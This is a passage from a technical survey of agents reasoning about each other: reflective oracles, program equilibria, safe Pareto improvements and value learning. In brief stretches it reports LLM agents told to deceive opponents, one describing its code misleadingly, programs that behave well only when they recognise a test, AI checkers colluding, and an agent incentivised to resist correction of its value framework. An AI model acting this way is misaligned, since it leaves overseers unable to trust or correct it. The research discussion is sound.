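Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress by building the models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent also has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on.

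Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100, and opening the prize door has a payoff of 10. Listening for a growl has a payoff of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.97, and the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7.

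In a two-player version, the tiger's position is drawn again at random whenever anyone opens a door. A level-0 agent might assume that someone opens a door on 20% of turns, which lowers its confidence after two growls to 0.95. A level-1 agent can do better if it knows that the other player starts out ignorant and opens a door once two growls agree. It can then be sure that nobody will open a door in the first two turns, and that after those turns the other player has heard two matching growls with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If it waits for a third growl, there is about a 75% chance that the other player opens a door and makes everything it has heard worthless, so it should open a door now.

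This precision requires a lot of computation. With M models at each level, a level-*l* agent has to solve on the order of M^*l* POMDPs. Ten models and three levels give about a thousand POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve.

In Matching Pennies, the choices never settle as the level rises. Suppose a level-0 matcher shows heads. Each higher level responds to the one below, so the level-1 mismatcher shows tails, the level-2 matcher shows tails, the level-3 mismatcher shows heads, and the level-4 matcher shows heads again. The matcher's choice flips every two levels, and every choice depends on the assumption about level 0. Agents also assume that everyone else is at a lower level, which is false when two agents at the same level meet.

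### A grain of truth

An agent can also start with a prior over many possible strategies for the other players and learn from what they do, instead of capping the levels. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, see all of each other's moves, and know their own payoffs but nothing about anyone else's. Each player chooses the best response to her beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that every player's prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that play then comes as close as you like to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

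The grain of truth, which is the prior probability w that a Bayesian forecaster gives to the truth, can be very small. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on the forecaster's total error, measured as its surprise beyond that of someone who knew the truth. The expected total over an infinite game is at most −log w. If w is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, so nearly all the forecasts must be nearly right.

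The proof needs more than accurate forecasts, because a player learns how the others behave only along the path that play takes. She may remain wrong about how they would respond to moves she never makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in their setting these errors hardly matter, because some approximate equilibrium among correctly informed players would produce almost the same play.

The condition is hard to meet because the players need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. One small example comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let strategy *g*ₜ cooperate until round *t* and defect from then on, but switch to permanent defection as soon as the other player defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies she faces, her best response is one of them. She cooperates until the other player seems likely to defect soon, then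 defects first. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. Against someone who might be playing tit-for-tat, a player can do better by defecting once and then returning to cooperation, which no strategy in the set does.

Adding the missing best response to the set may not solve the problem, because the other player then has a new strategy to consider. This changes her beliefs and so her best response, which may also be missing. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that needs no such additions. AIXI's prior doesn't provide one, since it leaves out AIXI itself.

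### Why Matching Pennies is hard to learn

For years most results on the problem were negative. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in games like Matching Pennies, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. The first is that players can learn to predict every strategy in the set. The second is that the set stays the same under simple changes such as swapping heads and tails. The third is that for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the randomising one always makes with at least some fixed probability. The fourth is that every player has a nearly best response in the set.

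Suppose the matcher's best response to her beliefs is a deterministic strategy B, and B is in the set. Then the set also contains a strategy for the mismatcher that computes what B will show next and shows the opposite. The matcher loses every round against this strategy, which contradicts the assumption that she learns to predict every strategy in the set, because a matcher who can predict her opponent wins.

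She could escape by randomising, but it is hard to see why a Bayesian would. If she thinks the mismatcher will show heads with probability 0.501, heads wins with probability 0.501 and tails with 0.499, so she should show heads every time. She is indifferent only if the probability is exactly one half. Dean Foster and Peyton Young turned this into a theorem in 2001. If you add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range, then with probability one the players are never exactly indifferent, so they never randomise. If they could still predict each other, each would exploit the other's moves, but they can't both do that at once. So they don't learn to predict each other, and play doesn't converge to equilibrium.

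### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for agents to forecast each other. They gave every agent access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

1. A program submits the code of some program T, an input x and a number p, and asks: does T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?
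2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds it likes.

(T might also run forever without any output. The oracle is then free to treat the missing probability as belonging to either output.)

The third rule is needed for programs like one that Leike and colleagues use as an example. The program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability ½, which is the threshold where the oracle may answer at random.

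An agent can use the oracle to forecast a probability. It asks whether the probability is greater than ½, then whether it is greater than ¼ or ¾, depending on the first answer, and after ten questions it knows the probability to within a thousandth. To choose between actions *a* and *b*, with values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(V(a) − V(b) + 1), and asks whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is yes if *a* is better and no if *b* is better. If they are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, and the agent follows it. If the agent instead compared ever finer estimates of V(a) and V(b), it would never finish when the two values were equal.

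In Matching Pennies, let *q* be the probability that the mismatcher shows heads. For the matcher, heads is worth *q* and tails is worth 1 − *q*, so the formula comes to ½(*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1) = *q*. The matcher therefore shows heads if she thinks the mismatcher is more likely than not to show heads, and the mismatcher shows heads unless he thinks the same of her.

- If *q* were above ½, she would always show heads, so he would always show tails and *q* would be 0.
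- If *q* were below ½, she would always show tails, so he would always show heads and *q* would be 1.

So *q* must be ½, and by the same argument she also shows heads with probability ½. Both forecasts are then correct, and both players are making a best response. Neither has a reason to randomise, because both are indifferent. The oracle's coin breaks the tie with the odds that keep them indifferent.

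Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues gave a construction that lists all possible questions and guesses answers to the first *k* of them, with probabilities rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It then runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps to check for contradictions. If there are none, it moves on to *k* + 1 with finer rounding, and if it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another guess. The guesses eventually approach a reflective oracle, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are. Such an oracle can't be run in practice, but it is weaker than a device that decides whether any given program halts, because its random answers hide the information needed for that.

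### Known and unknown games

The set of strategies consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all the ordinary computable ones. Since there are only as many strategies as programs, a prior can give each of them positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that behaves like a mixture of the whole set and show that it is also in the set. They then show that the set contains a best response to opponents who play the mixture, as the grain of truth problem requires.

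If the players know the game and it is one of Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games, the 1993 theorem applies: Bayesian players who use this mixture as their beliefs about each other end up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up playing heads and tails about half the time each. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the theorem would apply, and the later paper proved it.

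Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the set breaks his condition about deterministic strategies. If the programs are numbered, a strategy can ask the oracle in round *t* what program *t* is likely to show, and then show the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set has a number, so this strategy is certain to differ from it in some round. Foster and Young's argument fails because the payoffs must be computable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to them. The oracle also determines how to complete programs that never give an output, and this can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This is a legitimate way round both theorems, though it means that convergence depends on how the oracle breaks ties. Foster and Young's argument would still apply to a player who only estimated the probabilities, even very well.

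Often the players don't know the game either. Bayesian players can then get stuck even with a grain of truth. For example, an agent that starts out nearly sure that leaving the room is fatal will stay inside, so it may never learn that there is a better place outside. In repeated games with known payoffs, the agent can calculate what each move would earn, but here it can be wrong about the payoffs of actions it hasn't tried.

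Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, which makes an agent explore. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If it assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the world outside is pleasant, it will act on that hypothesis about 10% of the time. Their main theorem is that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the oracle's set of environments, then in any computable game the probability that each player is making a nearly best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that the other players exist. Since the oracle can be limit-computable, these strategies can be too.

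The theorem is weaker than it seems, because "best response" here means the best a player can do from its current situation. If leaving the room really is fatal, the agent will eventually die, and a dead agent is trivially doing as well as it can. So the players may reach equilibrium only after destroying everything that could be destroyed.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to agents that forecast themselves. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids planning far ahead. It keeps a prior over its own possible policies, uses it to predict its future behavior, and picks the best next action given that prediction. The argument that it comes to match AIXI depends on its real policy being among those it considers, so it needs a grain of truth about itself. The oracle's set of policies is the first constructed with this property, but the argument also needs a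 technical condition that remains unproved.

### When your own action is evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas the agents in Meulemans and colleagues' *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combine the two in hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis covers the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else and updates on each action it takes as well as on what it then observes, so it reasons as evidential decision theory recommends.

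In one example, such agents learn to cooperate. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates when it thinks the chance of facing a copy is above one half.

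Say α is 0.1, so both agents start by defecting. Copies always make the same moves, while two independent policies would match only by luck, so each round of matching moves is evidence for a copy. If a random policy from the pool would defect four times running with probability 0.07, the chance of a copy after four rounds is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.07) ≈ 0.61

and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But now suppose that α is 0.04 and that 5% of policies in the pool defect forever. However long the agents go on defecting, the probability never rises above 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05) ≈ 0.45, and they never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

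Mutual cooperation here isn't a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a different kind of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best response to its beliefs and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can include what the others will do *given* the agent's own action. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth about their universe come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. If an agent can't infer anything about the others from its beliefs about itself, the definition leads back to Nash equilibrium. It is also broader than correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through private signals from a shared source, because a player who ignores her signal there still expects the others to follow theirs.

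A subjective embedded equilibrium can depend on false beliefs that the agents never test. For example, two agents with nothing in common could each believe "if I defect, so will the other", cooperate forever, and never find out that the belief was false. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter version, in which all agents must use the same distribution over how their policies might be linked. This prevents each agent from having its own unfounded beliefs about the link, but two companies that each built one of the agents might not agree on the distribution.

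These agents need their own solution to the grain of truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to cover them. They also prove that an alternative exists, called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can forecast universes whose inhabitants use it too.

### Doing without a full forecast

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, accepts that reflective oracles show the grain of truth problem to be solvable, but doubts that they are the right solution. There are many reflective oracles, and the convergence results need all the agents to use the same one. In the game from the previous section, two players each demand $7 or $3 of a $10 pot. One consistent oracle could have the first player demand $7 and the second $3, and another could have the reverse. If the first player consults the first oracle and the second player consults the second, both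 demand $7 and get nothing. Sharing an oracle in effect fixes an equilibrium for every possible game before anyone starts to play, and choosing between equilibria is a large part of what agents who meet as strangers have to do.

Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest it might make sense for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Kosoy also finds it suspicious that the oracle seems to help only with other agents, when a good theory of learning should handle anything too complicated to simulate. She is less worried that the oracles are uncomputable, since a workable approximation may exist.

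Kosoy's alternative is to forecast the other agent only partially. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the other agent might do. Kosoy allows hypotheses that leave some of these probabilities open, and she represents them as sets of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis can require the second bit to be the opposite of the first without specifying how likely the first is to be 1. Another example is "He cooperates whenever I cooperated last time", which an agent can check without being able to simulate him. The agent's prior needs to include only some true constraints, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's prior needs to include a complete and correct hypothesis. This approach has grown into a theory called infra-Bayesianism.

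An agent like this can't maximise expected utility in the usual way, since it doesn't have a single probability for each outcome. One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case over the set. In Matching Pennies, if a matcher knows nothing about her opponent and shows heads with probability *p*, her worst-case probability of winning is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Her best choice is *p* = ½, so she randomises deliberately, and no oracle has to keep her exactly indifferent between heads and tails. If she learns that he shows heads at least 60% of the time, she shows heads every time and wins at least 60% of the rounds.

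Kosoy's first proposal, from before infra-Bayesianism, used a different rule, which was to minimise the largest possible regret, the shortfall from what you could have earned had you known the true distribution. In Matching Pennies this also gives ½, but in the division game the two rules give different answers. Demanding $3 guarantees at least $3 and demanding $7 guarantees nothing, so the worst-case rule selects $3. Minimising regret means demanding $7 with probability 0.4. Under either rule, reapplying the rule after each observation can lead the agent away from the policy it would have chosen at the start, so it may have to fix its whole policy in advance. It then faces some of the difficulties of updateless decision theory.

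Kosoy hoped to prove that such agents converge to Nash equilibrium, or at least to sensible play, but left this for further work. The division game shows why it may be difficult. Two agents who know nothing about each other and follow the worst-case rule both demand $3 and get $5 each, which is more than many cleverer agents get. If they play repeatedly, though, each may learn that the other always demands $3, and the best response to that is to demand $7.

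## Agents that can read each other's programs

An agent that can read another agent's program has more information than a forecast would give it, and it can make its own behaviour depend on what it reads. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units of utility per dollar, whoever pays for it, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar. If both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean streets. If the funds instead let programs decide and make those programs public, each could use a program that pays for climate work only if the other's program does too.

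A program game models agents that can read each other's programs. Each player submits a program that takes the other programs' source code as input and outputs an action in the original game, and the players receive the payoffs for those actions. A program that runs forever would leave the outcome undefined, so theorists either exclude such programs or, as in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), assign them a default action such as defecting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Because the players are the people who submit the programs, ordinary game theory applies to them, and the model doesn't require a theory of how a program should reason about another program that is reasoning about it.

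### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four separate works described this program between 1984 and 2004. With the payoffs used so far, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

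Even a causal decision theorist would submit this program, because submitting a different one causes the other player's program to defect. In the earlier example of near-copies, one copy's cooperation was only evidence that the other would cooperate.

The copy test is fragile because the two programs must match character for character. The two funds' programs would probably each contain code about their own town, and that difference alone would make them defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that even slightly different versions of the copy test defect against each other.

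### Searching for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that look for proofs about the other program's behaviour instead of comparing text. One of them cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. An unlimited search might never end, so later versions consider only proofs of up to *k* symbols. This limited version is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

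No one can exploit DupocBot, provided its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will. It is harder to see what it does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on. But the copies do cooperate:

1. Let P be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
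2. If P had a proof of at most *k* symbols, both copies would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the source code, so the proof system can itself prove "if P has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then P is true".
4. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that, if *k* is large enough, P does have a proof of at most *k* symbols.
5. Both copies find it and cooperate.

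Löb's theorem also produces a self-fulfilling proof in *Embedded Agency*, but that proof makes the agent take $5 instead of $10, while here it leads the programs to cooperate. Two DupocBots are in equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects will face defection. The argument depends on what the programs do, so it can still hold when people write them differently.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left this open in 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any valid proof into another of the same length, because payoffs appear in neither the programs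 nor the proof system. So either both programs find the proofs they search for or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which it never does. Neither therefore finds a proof, so DupocBot defects and exploits CupodBot, which cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a 2022 example of a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". With a large enough limit, this program defects against everyone, though Critch, Dennis and Russell thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A proof that it defects would also prove the "if" statement, because the condition would be false, and the program would therefore defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

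Errors like this are easy to make by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues put their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Versions of the AI model Claude wrote most of it, but the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proofs.

DupocBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely exploit them. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. If the other program searches for proofs itself, PrudentBot has to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit of *k* symbols. Two PrudentBots with the same limit cooperate if it does and both defect if it doesn't.

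### Simulating the other program

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, but a program can still run the network and see what it does. To stop two programs from running each other forever, Oesterheld designed one called εGroundedFairBot in 2019:

1. With a small probability ε, say 1%, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do whatever it does.

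When two of these programs play each other, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1% chance of stopping, so the chain ends with probability one, after 100 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so they all cooperate.

A program that always defects gets 5 from εGroundedFairBot 1% of the time and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.04, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. It also can't gain by cooperating only in simulations, because it receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

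With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 new ones on average, and the number can grow without end. Simulating one player chosen at random isn't always enough. If the first player sees the second defect, the second may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing the third, so the first doesn't know whom to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count is the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program in each earlier round, passing on the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, and then responds to the simulated history. Each simulated program has a lower count, so the simulations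 eventually end. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that program equilibrium allows.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's folk theorem describes what program equilibrium allows. A set of payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some set of strategies, with each player randomising independently if at all, yields those payoffs on average.
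- Each player gets at least her minimax payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, qualifies. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, which gives them 1.5 and 4. The player who gets 1.5 would rather have 3, but her payoff would fall to 1 or less if she broke the arrangement. If the players submit programs written for different equilibria, both may end up with 1.

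*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example of a commitment race in which reading each other's code doesn't help. Two people have AI assistants that must agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second time is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing. Suppose each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives in to any program that always demands the same time. Each then submits a program that always demands her own favourite time, and they never meet.

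Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up at mutual defection in program games, even though better equilibria exist.

### Improving a game without predicting it

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested a partial answer in 2022. Players who can't agree on how a game will turn out may still agree to replace it with another game that they would play the same way, but with better results for everyone. They called such a change a safe Pareto improvement (a Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off).

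Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra option, to concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so she never does it. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will accept a compromise such as tossing a coin. But they can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they do and who pays whom:

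| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the slips read "dare" and "swerve", for example, the first player dares, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3, which changes their payoffs from 8 and 0 to 5 and 3. If both slips read "dare", a lottery between both daring and both swerving gives each player −2 on average. Each payoff *v* in the original game, excluding the conceding column, becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. In every cell, at least one player does better and neither does worse. The players can therefore accept the new game without agreeing on what would have happened in the old one.

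The argument needs two assumptions. First, players never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the other players do, and removing such options doesn't change how they play the rest. Second, players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the options and the zero and unit of each player's utilities. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this second assumption formally. It seems reasonable because names, zeros and units don't affect a single agent's choices, but players who settle on the outcome with the highest total payoff would violate it. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the original game has one outcome with the highest total, 7, and the improved game has two. The players must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement.

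Some games have no safe improvement if the players can only pay each other. In Chicken without the extra option, every outcome except a crash already has the highest total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both slips read "dare". The players can afford this because they would then avoid the real crash. If each writes "dare" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players split the price. The sale must not affect what they write.

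There may also be many safe improvements, and the players have to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for program games. Each program has a default way to play and a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the defaults would give a bad result and the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, roughly, that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that a player who is indifferent chooses to be willing. Under these assumptions, each player is sure of at least what she would get from the efficient outcome she likes least. In the meeting example this is 1 instead of nothing. They also show that players may fail to do any better than this.

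### Language models as programmers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. With comments removed and every name replaced by a random string, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Today's models are much more capable and would probably do better.

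The model Kimi K2 then wrote programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take each other's. Each of the ten runs had ten matches, and before each new match the model could see its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

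The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents, and all three types did best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which higher-scoring types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

This is only weak evidence about program equilibrium. In a repeated game, players can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's past moves, without reading any code. The agents' programs mostly read code in the first match and later relied more on the history of play. The populations contained only three types, so the simulations don't rule out that another program would have done better.

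In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, and on 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the instructions included tit-for-tat as a suggested fallback, and tit-for-tat by itself could produce much the same figures.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the others' code. They report success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players have less reason to deceive each other in such tasks than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

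### Reading the code and trusting it

All of these constructions assume that a program can learn what it needs from the other's code. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network's parameters are of little use to another agent as a description of the network's behaviour, so they use readable code and a language model to interpret it. But DupocBot is safe because it relies on a proof, which can't be wrong, whereas a language model can misread code. Code can also be misleading. One of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents planned to predict its opponent's next move while describing its program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

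Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only an imperfect signal of which program they face. They used eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes. When the signal was based on behaviour and programs needed 80% confidence that they faced one they would cooperate with, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on the answers to open questions about proof length. They see the result partly as a warning, because cooperation between AI agents that are supposed to check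 each other is collusion.

Each player must run the program it shows the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but takes any action they choose, program equilibria without randomising have exactly the same outcomes as equilibria of the original game without randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. Testing a program without seeing its code has the same weakness if the program can recognise the tests, because it can cooperate in them and defect in the actual game.

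Finally, the players must know the payoffs. DupocBot's code doesn't mention them, but its owner submits it because she knows that mutual cooperation is better for her than mutual defection. Safe Pareto improvements require more knowledge of the payoffs, because the players have to check that the new game has the same structure as the old one and is at least as good for each of them in every cell. A player who is unsure of her own utilities can't always check this, even for her own payoffs.

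## Choosing when the agent is unsure of its own utility function

Unlike the forager, who knew how bad it would be to go hungry but not whether her mushroom was safe, a household robot may know everything about the mushroom and still not know what its owner would think of the meal. Expected utility theory seems to handle this easily. The agent can treat the correct utility function as another uncertain fact, assign each candidate a probability, and average over the candidates just as it averages over states.

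### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that works this way. It resembles AIXI, but it has a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a reward signal. At each step it takes the action *a* that maximises

Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history that could result, including everything the agent has already seen, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given all the evidence in *h*. The inner sum averages the utility of *h* over the candidate utility functions, and the outer sum averages the result over the possible histories.

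A reinforcement learner whose owner rewards it by saying "friendly" has a reason to make her say the word as often as possible. For Dewey's agent, the word is only a clue to what she values. *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, points out that such an agent might even do something it doesn't expect her to call friendly, if earlier clues suggest that she would value it.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates Dewey's agent with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or to his home. Suppose the drone thinks he probably wants it at work, and could also leave it at a café halfway between the two:

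| | He wants it at work (0.6) | He wants it at home (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to work | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fly home | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave it at the café | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The drone flies to the café, although neither candidate ranks the café first.

### When the uncertainty makes a difference

Suppose no evidence about the owner's wishes can ever reach the drone. Then P(U | h) is the same number, P(U), for every history, and the order of the sums can be changed:

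Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U) U(h) = Σₕ P(h | a) Ū(h), where Ū(h) = Σ_U P(U) U(h)

Ū is an ordinary utility function, the average of the candidates. Every action has the same value for the uncertain agent as for an agent that is certain its utility function is Ū, so the two agents make the same choices in every situation. A drone that valued the three deliveries at 6, 4 and 7 with certainty would also fly to the café, and an observer could not distinguish it from the uncertain drone by its choices.

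Now suppose the drone can check the owner's calendar before it takes off. If the calendar is always right, the drone can always get 10, so checking is worth 3. If the calendar is right 80% of the time, an entry for work raises the probability of work from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and an entry for home raises that of home from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. In both cases, following the calendar is better than going to the café, and the drone gets 8 on average. The drone with the fixed values would ignore the calendar and go to the café.

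A free observation can't make Dewey's agent worse off on average, as long as observing doesn't affect what the owner wants, because the agent can ignore what it sees. The observation is useful only if it could change what the agent does, so a smile or frown from the owner after the drone's last delivery has no value to the drone.

Even when evidence can arrive, the agent maximises a single function. The inner sum can be written as V(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) U(h), which gives each history one number. Under V, the value of a delivery depends on what the calendar showed, but V itself never changes. So Dewey's agent is unsure which candidate is right, but not about the pool of candidates or how evidence should change their probabilities. If the owner wants his sandwich at the gym and no candidate in the pool covers that, the drone cannot learn to go there from any calendar entry.

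Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, warn that an agent with this kind of uncertainty would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework itself, even if its designers found a flaw in the framework. They also show how a natural prior could go wrong. If the training examples label happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad, the simplest utility function that fits may assign high value to human-shaped things that look happy, and an agent that learned it might build smiling animatronic figures.

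### The missing common scale

The drone's calculation treats a 10 in one column as worth the same as a 10 in the other, and nothing in the theory justifies this. For example, an agent might assign equal probability to two candidate utility functions. The first, u₁, gives option A a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0. The second, u₂, gives A 0 and B 2. On average A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1, so the agent picks B. Multiplying u₁ by 3 doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it raises A's average to 1.5 while B's stays at 1, so the agent picks A.

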